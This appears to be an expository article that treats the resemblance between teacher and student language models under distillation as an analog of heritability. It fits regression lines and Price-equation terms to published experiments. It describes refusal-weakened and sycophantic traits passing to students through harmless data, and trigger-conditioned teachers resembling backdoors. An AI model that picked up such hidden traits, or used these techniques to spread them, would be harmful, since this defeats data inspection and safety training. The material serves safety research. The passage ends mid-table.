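# Measuring how closely student models resemble their teachers in behavior, as an analog of heritability

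## Parents and offspring, teachers and students: the background

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to move the abilities of a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, but the student can also pick up the teacher's habits. If a teacher refuses many requests, or agrees too readily with its users, its students may do the same. If one teacher refuses ten more requests in a hundred than another, how many more do its students refuse?

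Since the nineteenth century, biologists have asked how closely offspring resemble their parents. They plot each offspring's measurement against its parents', fit a straight line, and use the slope to estimate heritability, which lets breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection. The same plot can be made for language models, with one point for each distillation pair, meaning a teacher and a student trained from it. Each axis shows a trait score, a number for one behavior of one model under a stated test. The slope is the average increase in a student's score for each one-point increase in its teacher's score. The intercept is the predicted score of a student whose teacher scores zero. Whether the slope is a heritability in any useful sense is harder to settle, and depends on both what distillation does and what biologists assume when they fit their line.

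### How distillation works

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token according to those probabilities. Training shifts the probabilities by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside it. A base model is what a teacher or student starts as, before the training under study. In a typical experiment, a researcher tunes one copy of a base model to refuse more often, collects this teacher's answers to thousands of questions, and trains a student on them. The student starts as either a fresh copy of the same base model or a different base model.

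The idea of distillation dates from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two other Google researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*. They wanted to compress a group of models into one, and they did it by training the student on "soft targets", the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, instead of on the teacher's top answer alone. One image classifier gave a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. These probabilities include information that the label "dog" leaves out, namely that dogs look a lot like cats and hardly at all like cars.

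For a language model, the soft targets are the teacher's token probabilities. Getting them requires access to the teacher's inner workings, which the owner of a closed model does not give. Outsiders can still send a closed model questions and train a student on the text of its replies. In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it token by token.

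A theorem in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) explains why, in the ideal case, a student trained on its teacher's text comes to behave like its teacher. Standard training minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. By the theorem, a learner that minimizes expected cross-entropy on a body of text recovers the next-token probabilities behind that text if its class of models can express them. Otherwise, it learns the closest approximation the class allows, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). For example, if the student is only a table of counts and the teacher follows a certain phrase with "sorry" 30 times in 100, the student does the same.

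A perfect student with unlimited text would therefore match its teacher in every context that the text covers, and on tests made of such contexts the slope would be 1. Real students have limited text, and their tests often contain prompts unlike anything in it. Limited text is also more likely to leave out a teacher's rare behaviors than its common ones. A behavior that a teacher shows once in a thousand answers may never appear among the five hundred on which its student trains. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a similar loss in lineages of small word-prediction models, started on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, in which each model trained on samples from the one before. Over 12 generations the sampling lost rare variants, and fresh text replaced them, much as migration brings lost gene variants back into a population.

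### Heritability and Galton's heights

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a particular population that genetic differences account for. The usual version, written h², counts only additive effects, those that add up from one gene to the next: h² = V_A / V_P, where V_A is the additive genetic variance and V_P is the total variance of the trait. Heritability describes differences among individuals and has no meaning for a single individual. A heritability of 0.8 for height means that additive genetic differences account for four fifths of the variance in height, not that four fifths of anyone's height comes from genes. Heritability can also change when genes do not. If every child in a country began to eat equally well, one source of differences in height would disappear, V_P would shrink, and heritability would rise.

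Biologists can't observe V_A directly, so they infer it from the resemblance between relatives. The classic data come from the English scientist Francis Galton's 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, which reported on the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples. Galton multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, then averaged the two parents' heights to get what he called the "mid-parental" height, now called the midparent value. The children deviated from the population average of 68¼ inches by two thirds as much as their midparent did, on average. For example, parents who together averaged 71¼ inches, three inches above the population average, had children of about 70¼ inches, two inches above it. The statistical method of regression is named after this return toward the average, and the slope of two thirds is an estimate of heritability.

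The slope of a regression line depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Galton found a slope of 2/3 when predicting children's heights from midparents' heights, but predicting in the other direction gave 1/3, not the reciprocal, 3/2. The slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis, and midparents vary less than children because each is an average of two people. For models, the teacher's score belongs on the horizontal axis because the question is what a student will do given its teacher.

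### One parent, two parents, one teacher

In a sexual species, each parent passes on half of its genes, so the covariance between one parent's trait and the offspring's is V_A / 2. Dividing this by the variance among single parents, V_P, gives the slope of the regression of offspring on one parent, which is half the heritability. Regressing offspring on the midparent value, the average of the two parents, leaves the covariance at V_A / 2 but halves the variance to V_P / 2 if the parents are unrelated. The slope is then V_A / V_P, the full heritability.

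This works only if spouses do not resemble each other in the trait. Galton checked, and found 32 marriages between a tall and a short person and 27 between two tall or two short people. Three years later, in *Natural Inheritance*, he argued that the slope on a single parent must be half of two thirds, or one third, but conceded that his data were too scattered to test this.

In modern data, the slope on one parent is lower than the slope on the midparent, though not exactly half. *Quantile-specific heritability of plasma fibrinogen concentrations*, a study of a blood-clotting protein, found a slope of 0.272 on one parent and 0.416 on the midparent. Doubling the one-parent slope gives 0.544, which is too high because spouses resembled each other slightly (correlation 0.143). Dividing by 1.143 to correct for this gives a figure close to the study's 0.475.

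When a student has only one teacher, the slope needs no such correction, because everything the student inherits comes from that teacher. Infection is a similar one-parent case in biology. In *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait*, Bachmann, Turk and colleagues (2017) treated the person who passes on HIV as the parent and the person infected as the offspring. Their trait was the set-point viral load, the level at which the virus settles in the blood, and they took the slope directly as its heritability.

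Their heritability estimates ranged from 8% to 46%, depending on which patients counted as a pair. The estimates were 32% to 46% for pairs whose viruses were nearly identical genetically, and lower when looser criteria included pairs separated by more viral evolution. In a laboratory distillation experiment, the experimenter creates the teacher-student pairs, so they are known. For models that companies have released, the teacher is often a guess, and wrong guesses could lower the estimated resemblance in much the same way.

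Parents and offspring also share homes and diets, and the regression cannot tell that resemblance from the genetic kind. Lee and Han (2025), in *BIGFAM*, give a formula which, for one parent and one child, reduces to

slope = V_G / 2 + V_S

with V_G the genetic share of the variance and V_S the share due to common environment. The genetic part counts half and the environmental part counts in full. Across 81 human traits their average estimates were 0.353 and 0.043. Put into the formula, these give a slope of about 0.22, of which a fifth is shared environment.

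The closest analog of a shared home among language models is a shared base model. If a study covers several base models, and the teacher and student in each pair start from the same one, pairs built on a cautious base will have cautious teachers and cautious students even if distillation passes on nothing. The slope will then be too steep. If every pair uses the same base, that base cannot produce differences between pairs, so it shifts the intercept but not the slope. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through training data unrelated to it, suggest that sharing a base may still strengthen transmission itself. When bases differ, adding the base model to the regression as a covariate does not fully correct the slope because, as Bachmann and colleagues point out, a covariate in a parent-offspring regression accounts for its effect on the offspring but not on the parent.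 They instead used a mixed-effects model, which treats each pair as a group and compares the variance between groups with the total variance.

### The breeder's equation and the Price equation

Breeders care about heritability because of a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the parents chosen for breeding minus the average of their whole generation. The response, R, is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. With Galton's ratio of two thirds, breeding only from couples three inches above the norm would raise the next generation's average by two inches.

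For models, the slope takes the place of h². If it is 0.6, and a developer picks teachers whose sycophancy scores average 10 points below those of all the candidates, the students should average 6 points below the students that the whole pool would have produced. Breeders normally assume that the average would stay the same without selection, so they can compare the new generation with either the old one or an unselected new one. Developers can't assume this in distillation, because training on any teacher's text, even an average one's, may raise or lower every student's score.

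The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, keeps track of that movement. In the form most convenient here it reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For a set of teachers and their students the symbols mean the following.

- z is a teacher's trait score.
- w is the number of students that the teacher has (its "fitness"), and w̄ is the average of w over all teachers, including those with no students.
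- Δz is the average score of a teacher's students minus the teacher's own score.
- Δz̄ is the average score of all students minus the average score of all teachers.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of student numbers and trait scores across teachers. This is the selection term, positive when high-scoring teachers have more students.
- E(w Δz) is the average over teachers of w times Δz. This is the transmission term: students differing from their own teachers, weighted by the number of students.

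In an invented example, three teachers refuse 20, 50 and 80 percent of a set of requests. The first has no students, the second has one that refuses 47 percent, and the third has two that refuse 70 and 66 percent. The teachers average 50 percent and the students 61, a rise of 11 points. The mean number of students per teacher, w̄, is 1. The selection term is (0×20 + 1×50 + 2×80)/3 − 1×50 = 20, and the transmission term is (1×(−3) + 2×(−12))/3 = −9. The average rose by 20 points because stricter teachers had more students, and fell by 9 because the students were less strict than their teachers.

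Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the formula by assigning each offspring to exactly one parent, just as each student in distillation usually has one teacher. (His version uses relative fitness, so w̄ is 1 and drops out.) He stresses that the result is an identity. It follows from the definitions and holds for any numbers, so it can't predict anything by itself. Forecasting the next round of training requires something that carries over from this round. The regression line is a candidate, because if students' scores lie on a straight line against their teachers', the slope and intercept, together with the teachers' scores and the number of students each teacher has, determine the transmission term.

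"Transmission" is a slightly misleading name for that term, which Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, describes as everything other than selection. In Mann's example, a grocer has three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper handles all of them, bruising each and lowering its quality by 0.05, then buys the best. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket. Selection contributes 0.4 and "transmission" −0.05, although no apple has transmitted anything to another. A training recipe that lowered every student's refusal rate by five points, whoever the teacher was, would also count as transmission. To separate that uniform loss from what the teacher passes on, an experiment needs control students, trained identically on data from an unmodified or trait-free teacher.

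### Uses outside genetics

Price meant his equation to apply well beyond genes. In 2014 El Mouden, André and colleagues used it to build a general framework for cultural change in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, and other researchers have applied it to language change and to knowledge in open collaborations. The most useful of these works for thinking about distillation is a skeptical paper, Nettle's *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020). Nettle defines a singer's cultural fitness as the number of people who learn from that singer, and treats the unpredictability of the songs as the trait. He argues that the transmission term is usually about zero in genetics, because DNA copying is faithful and mutation has no preferred direction. But people who learn a song forget the odd turns and fill in something more obvious, so their errors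 tend to make songs more predictable.

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations under different rules. In one run, learners favored simple songs and reproduced them accurately on average. In another, they chose whom to learn from at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred complicated songs but simplified them more than this preference could offset. Average complexity fell along nearly the same curve in all three. So a decline in a trait such as sycophancy from one generation of models to the next would not show that anyone had selected against it. In this respect, distillation is more like song-learning than genetic inheritance, because a student already has tendencies from its base model when it trains on its teacher's text.

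Nettle doubts that culture is an inheritance system, except as a metaphor. Inheritance requires that influence run one way, from ancestor to descendant, and that we can tell which ancestors influenced whom. Neither condition holds when two people revise a theory together. Nettle also borrows a remark from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to the effect that something with too many parents has none. Laboratory distillation meets both conditions easily, and better than most human culture does, because training the student doesn't change the teacher and the experimenter knows the source of every line of training text. A commercial model trained on web text full of other models' writing meets them less well.

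*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation directly to language models, as an accounting tool for traits that a model picks up during post-training even though the reward does not explicitly target them. Post-training is the tuning that follows a model's initial training on general text.

For the regression itself, the closest precedent in machines comes from robotics. De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021), in *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, bred simulated robots made of blocks and motorized joints, 100 to a generation for 50 generations, selecting for speed. They regressed each offspring's traits on the average of its two parents' and took the slope as heritability. They did this under two genetic encodings: a tree that lists the robot's parts directly, and an L-system, a set of rewriting rules from which the body grows. The slopes for the first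 generation of parents were these:

| Trait | Tree encoding | L-system encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of limbs | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Balance | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Proportion | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The L-system populations started with faster individuals, but speed rose more quickly under the tree encoding over the first ten generations, as the breeder's equation would predict from the tree encoding's steeper slope. Later, the L-system estimates became erratic because its robots had become so similar in most traits that the regression was fitting a line to a tight cluster of points. This is why balance had a slope of almost 1 in the last generation. An estimate from teachers that barely differ in refusal would be equally uninformative.

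### Where the analogy is loose

Language models have no genes. A teacher passes text or a table of probabilities to its student, and training spreads the effect over the student's weights, so there is no additive genetic variance for the slope to estimate. The slope is therefore not limited to the range from 0 to 1, as a share of variance would be. A student may overshoot its teacher or move in the opposite direction.

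In genetics, the slope is also a share of variance, because parents and offspring fit the same additive model and vary to about the same extent. With models, the two can differ, even when the slope is sizable, because the experimenter decides how far apart the teachers are. Suppose that the slope is 0.5 and that students scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the teachers' scores have a standard deviation of 10, differences between teachers account for half of the variance among students. If the teachers' standard deviation is 30 instead, the share rises to 90%, although the slope is still 0.5. Correlations also change with the teachers' spread, which is a good reason to report the slope and to treat correlations with suspicion.

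A distillation experiment may also have only two or three teachers, whereas Galton had 205 couples. With two teachers, a straight line always fits their students' averages perfectly, so the experiment can't test whether the relation is linear. Training more students from each teacher only makes the two averages more precise. Any other difference between the two teachers also affects the slope.

People agree on how to measure height, but Galton often could not tell whether his subjects had kept their shoes on, and he estimated that a single measurement was off by more than two thirds of an inch about half the time. A refusal rate, by contrast, depends on which requests the tester sends and on who or what decides whether a reply is a refusal. Random error in the teachers' scores flattens the regression line. Bachmann and colleagues saw a similar effect when they included patients whose viral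 load fluctuated or had an unknown pattern, and their heritability estimates fell by 10% on average.

Finally, the slope depends on the population and the procedure that produced it. The heritability of the robots' speed was 0.74 or 0.35, depending on how the program stored their bodies. In distillation, the corresponding choices are the base models, the amount and kind of training text, and the length of training. A slope measured under one set of choices is at best a guess at the slope under another.

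## Refusal: computing a slope and a transmission term from one experiment

Fitting a parent-offspring line requires several teachers that differ in one trait, and at least one student from each. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, built such a series of teachers for refusal. They took two open chat models with about seven billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and weakened each model's refusals in five steps. Including the unmodified version, this gave six teachers per model, ranging from one that complies with almost no harmful requests to one that complies with nearly all of them.

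### Six teachers and six students

All the teachers answered harmless questions from the same set of 1,000. The researchers discarded repetitive or broken answers and kept a question only if both the weakened teacher and the unmodified one had answered it properly. They then trained one student on each teacher's answers. Every student started from the same chat model as its teacher. Training was identical for all students and made three passes over the data, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The student of the unmodified teacher is the control student.

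The students' training data contained no harmful requests. The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was safe. The trait score here is the compliance rate, which is the percentage of unsafe replies.

| Teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Transfer ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
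| Unmodified | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Step 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 5 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Step 2 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Step 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Step 4 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Step 5 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

Students of the most weakened teachers clearly changed. The last Qwen student, trained only on harmless questions and their answers, complied with 60 requests (95% confidence interval 49.7 to 69.4). The interval for its control student was 2.8 to 12.5.

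### The transfer ratio

Konig and colleagues summarize each pair with a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (teacher − unmodified teacher)

For the last Qwen pair, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. A ratio of 0 means nothing passed on, and 1 means the student changed as much as its teacher. Subtracting the control student's score removes the effect that training on any teacher's answers would have had. Here that effect was very small, since the control students scored only one or two points above the unmodified teachers.

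The ratio is useful when the teacher has changed a lot. When it has hardly changed, the denominator is close to zero and the result means almost nothing. At step 1 the Qwen teacher complied with one more request than the unmodified version, and its student with one more than the control student, so the ratio is a perfect 1.00. One more unsafe reply from the student would have made it 2, and one fewer would have made it 0. The −0.08 for Llama at step 2 comes from a student that complied with one request where the control student complied with two. Konig and colleagues put both down to noise. (How much noise a 100-prompt test adds is a topic for later.)

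On a plot of students against teachers, each ratio is the slope of a line through two points, the control pair and one other. A regression uses all six points, and pairs whose teachers barely differ have little influence on it. Leaving out the step 1 Qwen pair lowers the simple average of the ratios from 0.54 to 0.43 but moves the regression slope only from 0.53 to 0.55.

### Fitting the lines

Konig and colleagues stop at the ratios. The lines below, and all the calculations that follow from them, are new arithmetic on their table. Ordinary least squares, with one point per distillation pair, gives

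Qwen: student = 1.6 + 0.53 × teacher

Llama: student = −1.2 + 0.30 × teacher

If one Qwen teacher complies with ten more harmful requests in a hundred than another, its student complies with about five more than the other teacher's student. The figure for Llama is three.

The slope would be the same if the trait were refusal instead of compliance, but the intercept would change. If every reply that is not unsafe counts as a refusal, the Qwen line becomes student = 45.3 + 0.53 × teacher. The intercept is the predicted refusal rate for the student of a teacher that never refuses, which is an extrapolation just beyond the most compliant teacher in the experiment. Both lines describe the same students, so the intercept of 45 does not show a strong tendency to refuse whatever the teacher does.

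Each line is fitted to data from a single base model, so a shared base cannot have inflated either slope. Pooling the two models could inflate the slope if one were cautious and the other permissive. Here the two sets of teachers happen to have nearly the same average compliance (44.3% and 42.5%), but the pooled slope of 0.40 still doesn't match the slope for either Qwen or Llama.

### From the line to the transmission term

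A slope of 0.53 does not by itself reveal how far the average will move from teachers to students. The Price equation supplies the missing parts. With z and w as before, let z′ be the average score of a teacher's students. The regression line is

z′ = a + bz + e

where a is the intercept, b the slope, and e the residual, the distance by which the students of that teacher fall above or below the line. Least squares makes the residuals average zero across teachers. The difference between students and their own teacher is then

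Δz = z′ − z = a + (b − 1)z + e

The transmission term, divided by the mean number of students w̄, is the average of Δz when each teacher counts once for every student it has. Under that weighting, a stays as it is. The average of e becomes Cov(w, e)/w̄, which is zero unless teachers with many students tend to lie on one side of the line. The average of z becomes z̄ + S, where z̄ is the plain average of the teachers and S = Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term divided by w̄, equal to the breeder's selection differential. Therefore

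transmission = a + (b − 1)(z̄ + S) + Cov(w, e)/w̄

Adding the selection term S gives the whole change in the average:

Δz̄ = bS + [a + (b − 1)z̄] + Cov(w, e)/w̄

The first part, bS, is the breeder's equation. The part in brackets is the change that would occur if every teacher had the same number of students. The last part corrects for any link, chance or systematic, between how many students a teacher has and how those students deviate from the line.

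The same three-part formula appears in Equation of the Month's *The Breeder's Equation* (2013), a short note from theoretical ecologists at Lund University. The formula goes back to Heywood's *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation* (2005), which splits the Price equation into five parts. Heywood defined heritability as the slope of offspring on parent and argued that the textbook ratio of genetic to total variance approximates that slope, rather than the slope being an estimate of the ratio. This definition suits language models, for which we have only the slope.

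Breeders usually drop every term except bS. According to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, this requires a linear relationship between parents and offspring, residuals unrelated to the number of offspring, and an average that would not change without selection. The last condition fails badly in the Qwen experiment. When every teacher has the same number of students, so that there is no selection, the average still falls 19.2 points, from 44.3% among the teachers to 25.2% among the students.

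### A worked example

Suppose a developer prefers the stricter Qwen teachers and trains ten students: three from the unmodified teacher, two each from steps 1 and 2, and one each from steps 3, 4 and 5. Suppose also that each student scores the same as the one student trained from that teacher in the experiment.

The calculation is easiest in the form given by Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, which weights each ancestor by the fraction of descendants that come from it. Three averages are enough:

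- The six teachers, counted once each, average 44.3%.
- The same teachers, counted once per student, average 30.2%.
- The ten students average 18.2%.

Going from 44.3 to 30.2 is selection, −14.1 points. Going from 30.2 to 18.2 is transmission, −12.0 points. The total is −26.1.

The regression formula divides the same total differently. The slope times the selection differential is 0.53 × (−14.1) = −7.5, the part in brackets is −19.2, and the residual part is 0.5. These add up to −26.1, apart from rounding. Only about half of the developer's selection shows up in the students, because they differ from one another about half as much as their teachers do. The Price equation's selection term is the full −14.1, so its transmission term includes +6.6 to offset the half that doesn't show up. Adding this and the residual to −19.2 gives the transmission term of −12.0, again apart from rounding.

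Changing the numbers of students changes the transmission term even though the line stays exactly where it was:

| Students per teacher, from unmodified to step 5 | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −19.2 | −19.2 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | −14.1 | −12.0 | −26.1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | +14.9 | −25.5 | −10.6 |

In the last row, the developer favors the most compliant teachers, perhaps because they also seem the most helpful. Selection alone would raise average compliance by 14.9 points, but the average still falls because students of very compliant teachers are far less compliant than the teachers themselves. As in Nettle's song simulations, someone who looked only at the averages would misjudge what had been selected.

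The intercept matters as much as the slope. If a different training recipe made every Qwen student comply with 12 more requests in a hundred, the slope would still be 0.53, but the transmission term in the second row of the table would be zero. An experimenter who published only the slope would miss this difference between the two recipes.

The slope of 0.53 treats each teacher as one point, so it doesn't depend on how many students each teacher has. If each of the ten students were a point instead, teachers with three students would count three times, and the line would become student = 2.7 + 0.51 × teacher. Heywood distinguishes these as heritability measured before and after selection. Weighting by students has the advantage of removing the residual part, since the residuals then average zero across students, but a developer can't know the weighted slope before deciding how many students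 to train. Here the two slopes differ little because the points lie fairly close to the line.

These numbers depend on treating whole models as the members of the population, because the same shift in behavior can count as transmission between models but as selection among replies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies the Price equation within a single training run, where the members of the population are prompts paired with replies. A sycophantic reply is sycophantic whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term for such a trait is zero and the whole change counts as selection. A student model, by contrast, is a new individual with its own score, which may differ from its teacher's, so the transmission term can be nonzero.

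### What the straight line hides

Both lines fit well by the usual measure: the teacher's score accounts for 92% of the variance among the Qwen students and 89% among the Llama students. But the Llama line predicts an impossible compliance rate of −0.9% for the student of the unmodified teacher. It also predicts 12% for the student of the step 3 teacher, but that student scored 5%.

Llama students' compliance barely rises until the teacher is badly degraded. When the teacher's compliance rises from 1% to 45%, the student's rises from 2% to 5%, a slope of 0.07. From there to the last teacher, at 97%, the slope is 0.54. If a developer replaced the 45% teacher with the 4% one, the regression line would predict a drop of 12 percentage points in the student's compliance, but the actual drop would be 2. Replacing the 97% teacher with the 45% one would lower the student's compliance by 28 points,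 while the line predicts 15.

When the relation is curved, the teachers' average is not enough to predict the students' average. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* makes this point about two groups of parents with the same mean but different spreads. The Llama table contains nearly such a case. The unmodified and step 4 teachers average 47.5% and their students average 13.5%, while the step 3 teacher scores 45% and its student scores 5%. One very compliant teacher among strict ones therefore does more harm than several moderately compliant ones.

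Biologists meet the same problem. Rice (2011), in *The Place of Development in Mathematical Evolutionary Theory*, lists evidence of curved parent-offspring relations for body weight in mice and chickens, milk yield in cattle and several traits in fruit flies. In one of the fruit fly studies cited there, the response divided by the selection differential changed with the strength of selection, so no single heritability could describe the trait. Rice adds curved terms to the regression without changing the original slope. Six pairs are too few to support many such terms, but they do show that the Llama slope of 0.30 is an average of two quite different regimes.

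The Llama results do show a change, as Konig and colleagues say. The 95% confidence interval for the step 4 student, 17.5 to 34.3, does not overlap the control student's, 0.6 to 7.0. It is harder to tell whether the change is the sharp threshold they describe, because the teacher itself jumped from 45% to 94% in the same step and the experiment has no teacher in between. The student's 20-point rise could have come all at once when the teacher passed some critical level, or gradually as the teacher's rate increased. Testing a few more teachers between 50% and 90% would settle the question.

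For Qwen the rise is continuous, though not straight either. It is steepest at the top, where the teacher goes from 83% to 92% and the student from 41% to 60%. Part of this is probably due to the scale. The score of a teacher that already complies with 83% of requests can rise by only 17 points, so a further weakening that hardly shows in its own score may still show in its student's. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of unsafe replies to safe ones, have no upper limit. When they replace the percentages, the Qwen points lie almost on a straight line, and the teacher's score accounts for 98% of the variance among students. The Llama points still do not form a straight line, and the share falls to 80%, although this scale exaggerates small differences, such as that between 1% and 3%, which are mostly noise.

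At step 3, the Llama teacher had gained 44 points and its student 3, while the Qwen teacher had gained 55 and its student 19. Konig and colleagues suggest that the student's own safety training competes with whatever its teacher's answers carry, and that Llama's is stronger. They reject the simpler explanation that mildly weakened teachers leave too little trace in their answers for any student to pick up, since Qwen students did change at the same settings. But the same settings may not leave equally strong traces in both models' answers. With only one model of each kind, any difference between Llama and Qwen could be responsible.

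Transmission can also depend on a threshold amount of training text. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements, then had it write sequences of random numbers. They trained students on between 100 and 8,000 of these sequences. Sycophancy jumped to about 94% at around 250 sequences and stayed within about ten points of that level as the number grew. The experiment can't provide a slope because it had only one sycophantic teacher. But it suggests that an experimenter who stopped at 100 sequences might report that the trait does not pass on, while one who used 500 might report that it passes on almost completely. The results call for some caution because a small program classified replies as sycophantic by measuring sentence similarity.

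### How far to trust the slopes

The Llama slope depends heavily on its last two points, and the last one is dubious. At step 5 the weakening had damaged the teacher's language as well as its refusals, and 19% of its replies to the harmful requests were degenerate, up from 1% at step 4. Konig and colleagues consider step 4 the more reliable measurement. Without step 5, the slope drops from 0.30 to 0.24. The Qwen teachers produced no degenerate replies at any step.

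Each teacher also has only one student. Two students of the same teacher, trained on the data in different random orders, might differ by several points, and the table doesn't show by how much. The residuals therefore combine the curvature of the true relation with chance variation in training and testing. Training three or four students per teacher would separate the chance variation from the curvature.

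A more basic doubt is whether the students inherited the loss of refusal in particular. The control student shows only that training on the unmodified teacher's answers has almost no effect. Any equally strong disturbance of the teacher, even one unrelated to refusal, might change its answers in ways that weaken a student's safety training. Konig and colleagues suggest testing this in future work. If so, the slope would still predict students' compliance in experiments like this one, but calling it inheritance of refusal would be misleading.

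It is also uncertain how the trait is transmitted. The questions were harmless, and Konig and colleagues treat the effect as subliminal. But a teacher that refuses less may also write with fewer warnings and caveats, even about cooking or travel. A student could learn that franker manner from the visible text and carry it over to harmful requests. The slope would be about the same in that case, but someone inspecting the training data would have a much better chance of anticipating the problem.

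The slopes of 0.53 and 0.30 also do not apply to every kind of refusal. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used teachers that almost always refused when a rare trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, no more than the 2.2% refused by untouched models, while students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities refused 20% on average. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused at least 95% of harmless requests. After on-policy distillation limited to harmful prompts and a few safety-related tokens, the students refused only 1% to 4% of harmless requests, about as many as the models they started from.

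Both results fit the idea that a student learns only the teacher behavior that its training elicits. Text the teacher writes without the trigger reveals little about how it behaves when the trigger is present, though its full output probabilities evidently carry some information about this. Training only on harmful requests does little to make a student start refusing harmless ones. A weakened refusal like Konig's seems to be a broader change that affects even answers to ordinary questions.

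## Sycophancy: fifteen students regressed on their teachers

Each student in the refusal experiment had one teacher, but the 15 students in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had two each. They learned to prefer one teacher's answers and avoid the other's. The paper includes its own regression of students on teachers for sycophancy. The line fits well, but the second teacher changes what the regression measures.

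### The trait and the test

The trait is sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer to a factual question after the user objects. (Flattery and deference to a user's opinions are different kinds of sycophancy.) The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Only 1,032 of its 14,042 test questions got a correct first answer from all 49 models in the study, and Blank and colleagues used 1,000 of these, so every model started with the same correct answers. They paired each answer with each of 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The trait score is the percentage of these 11,000 exchanges in which the model switches to a wrong answer. This many exchanges keeps the margin of error from testing to at most about one percentage point for the students in the regression.

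The second reply had to be a single letter. This may matter because, according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model has no room to finish reasoning, giving in to the user and correcting itself look like one general tendency to change the answer. Since every first answer here was correct, the test can't distinguish a model that defers to users from one that changes its answers easily.

### Learning from a contrast

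Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled preferred and the other rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO rewards the model only for how much further upward the preferred answer's probability has shifted, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected answer's.

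Blank and colleagues worked with OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and the intermediate versions. In about half of its preference data, or about 125,000 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion) wrote every rejected one. Nobody judged the individual answers. The method comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a student can improve by learning the difference between a weak model and a weaker one, even when the student is already as good as either.

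One of their experiments shows how little this resembles copying. They started with a Llama model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After it imitated answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After it learned to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, far more than either example. With the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1. The student had learned to change the number of headings in the preferred direction.

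Something similar seems to happen with sycophancy. OLMo-3-7B gave in to 12.5% of objections before preference training and 31.6% after, although the preference data contain almost no sycophancy to copy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and the model did not agree sycophantically in any of them. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, labeled 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged as most responsible did not lower the student's sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which uses the same setting, could not locate the signal in the data either.

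### The regression

For the regression, Blank and colleagues had nine teachers from three model families answer the same prompts. They then trained 15 new students, each with two teachers from the same family. All the students started from the version of OLMo-3-7B that scores 12.5%. The table below includes the original pairing as a sixteenth student. Teachers' own scores are in brackets, and a dash means nobody trained that student.

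| Larger teacher | Smaller teacher | Student preferring the larger | Student preferring the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 | 0.6 |
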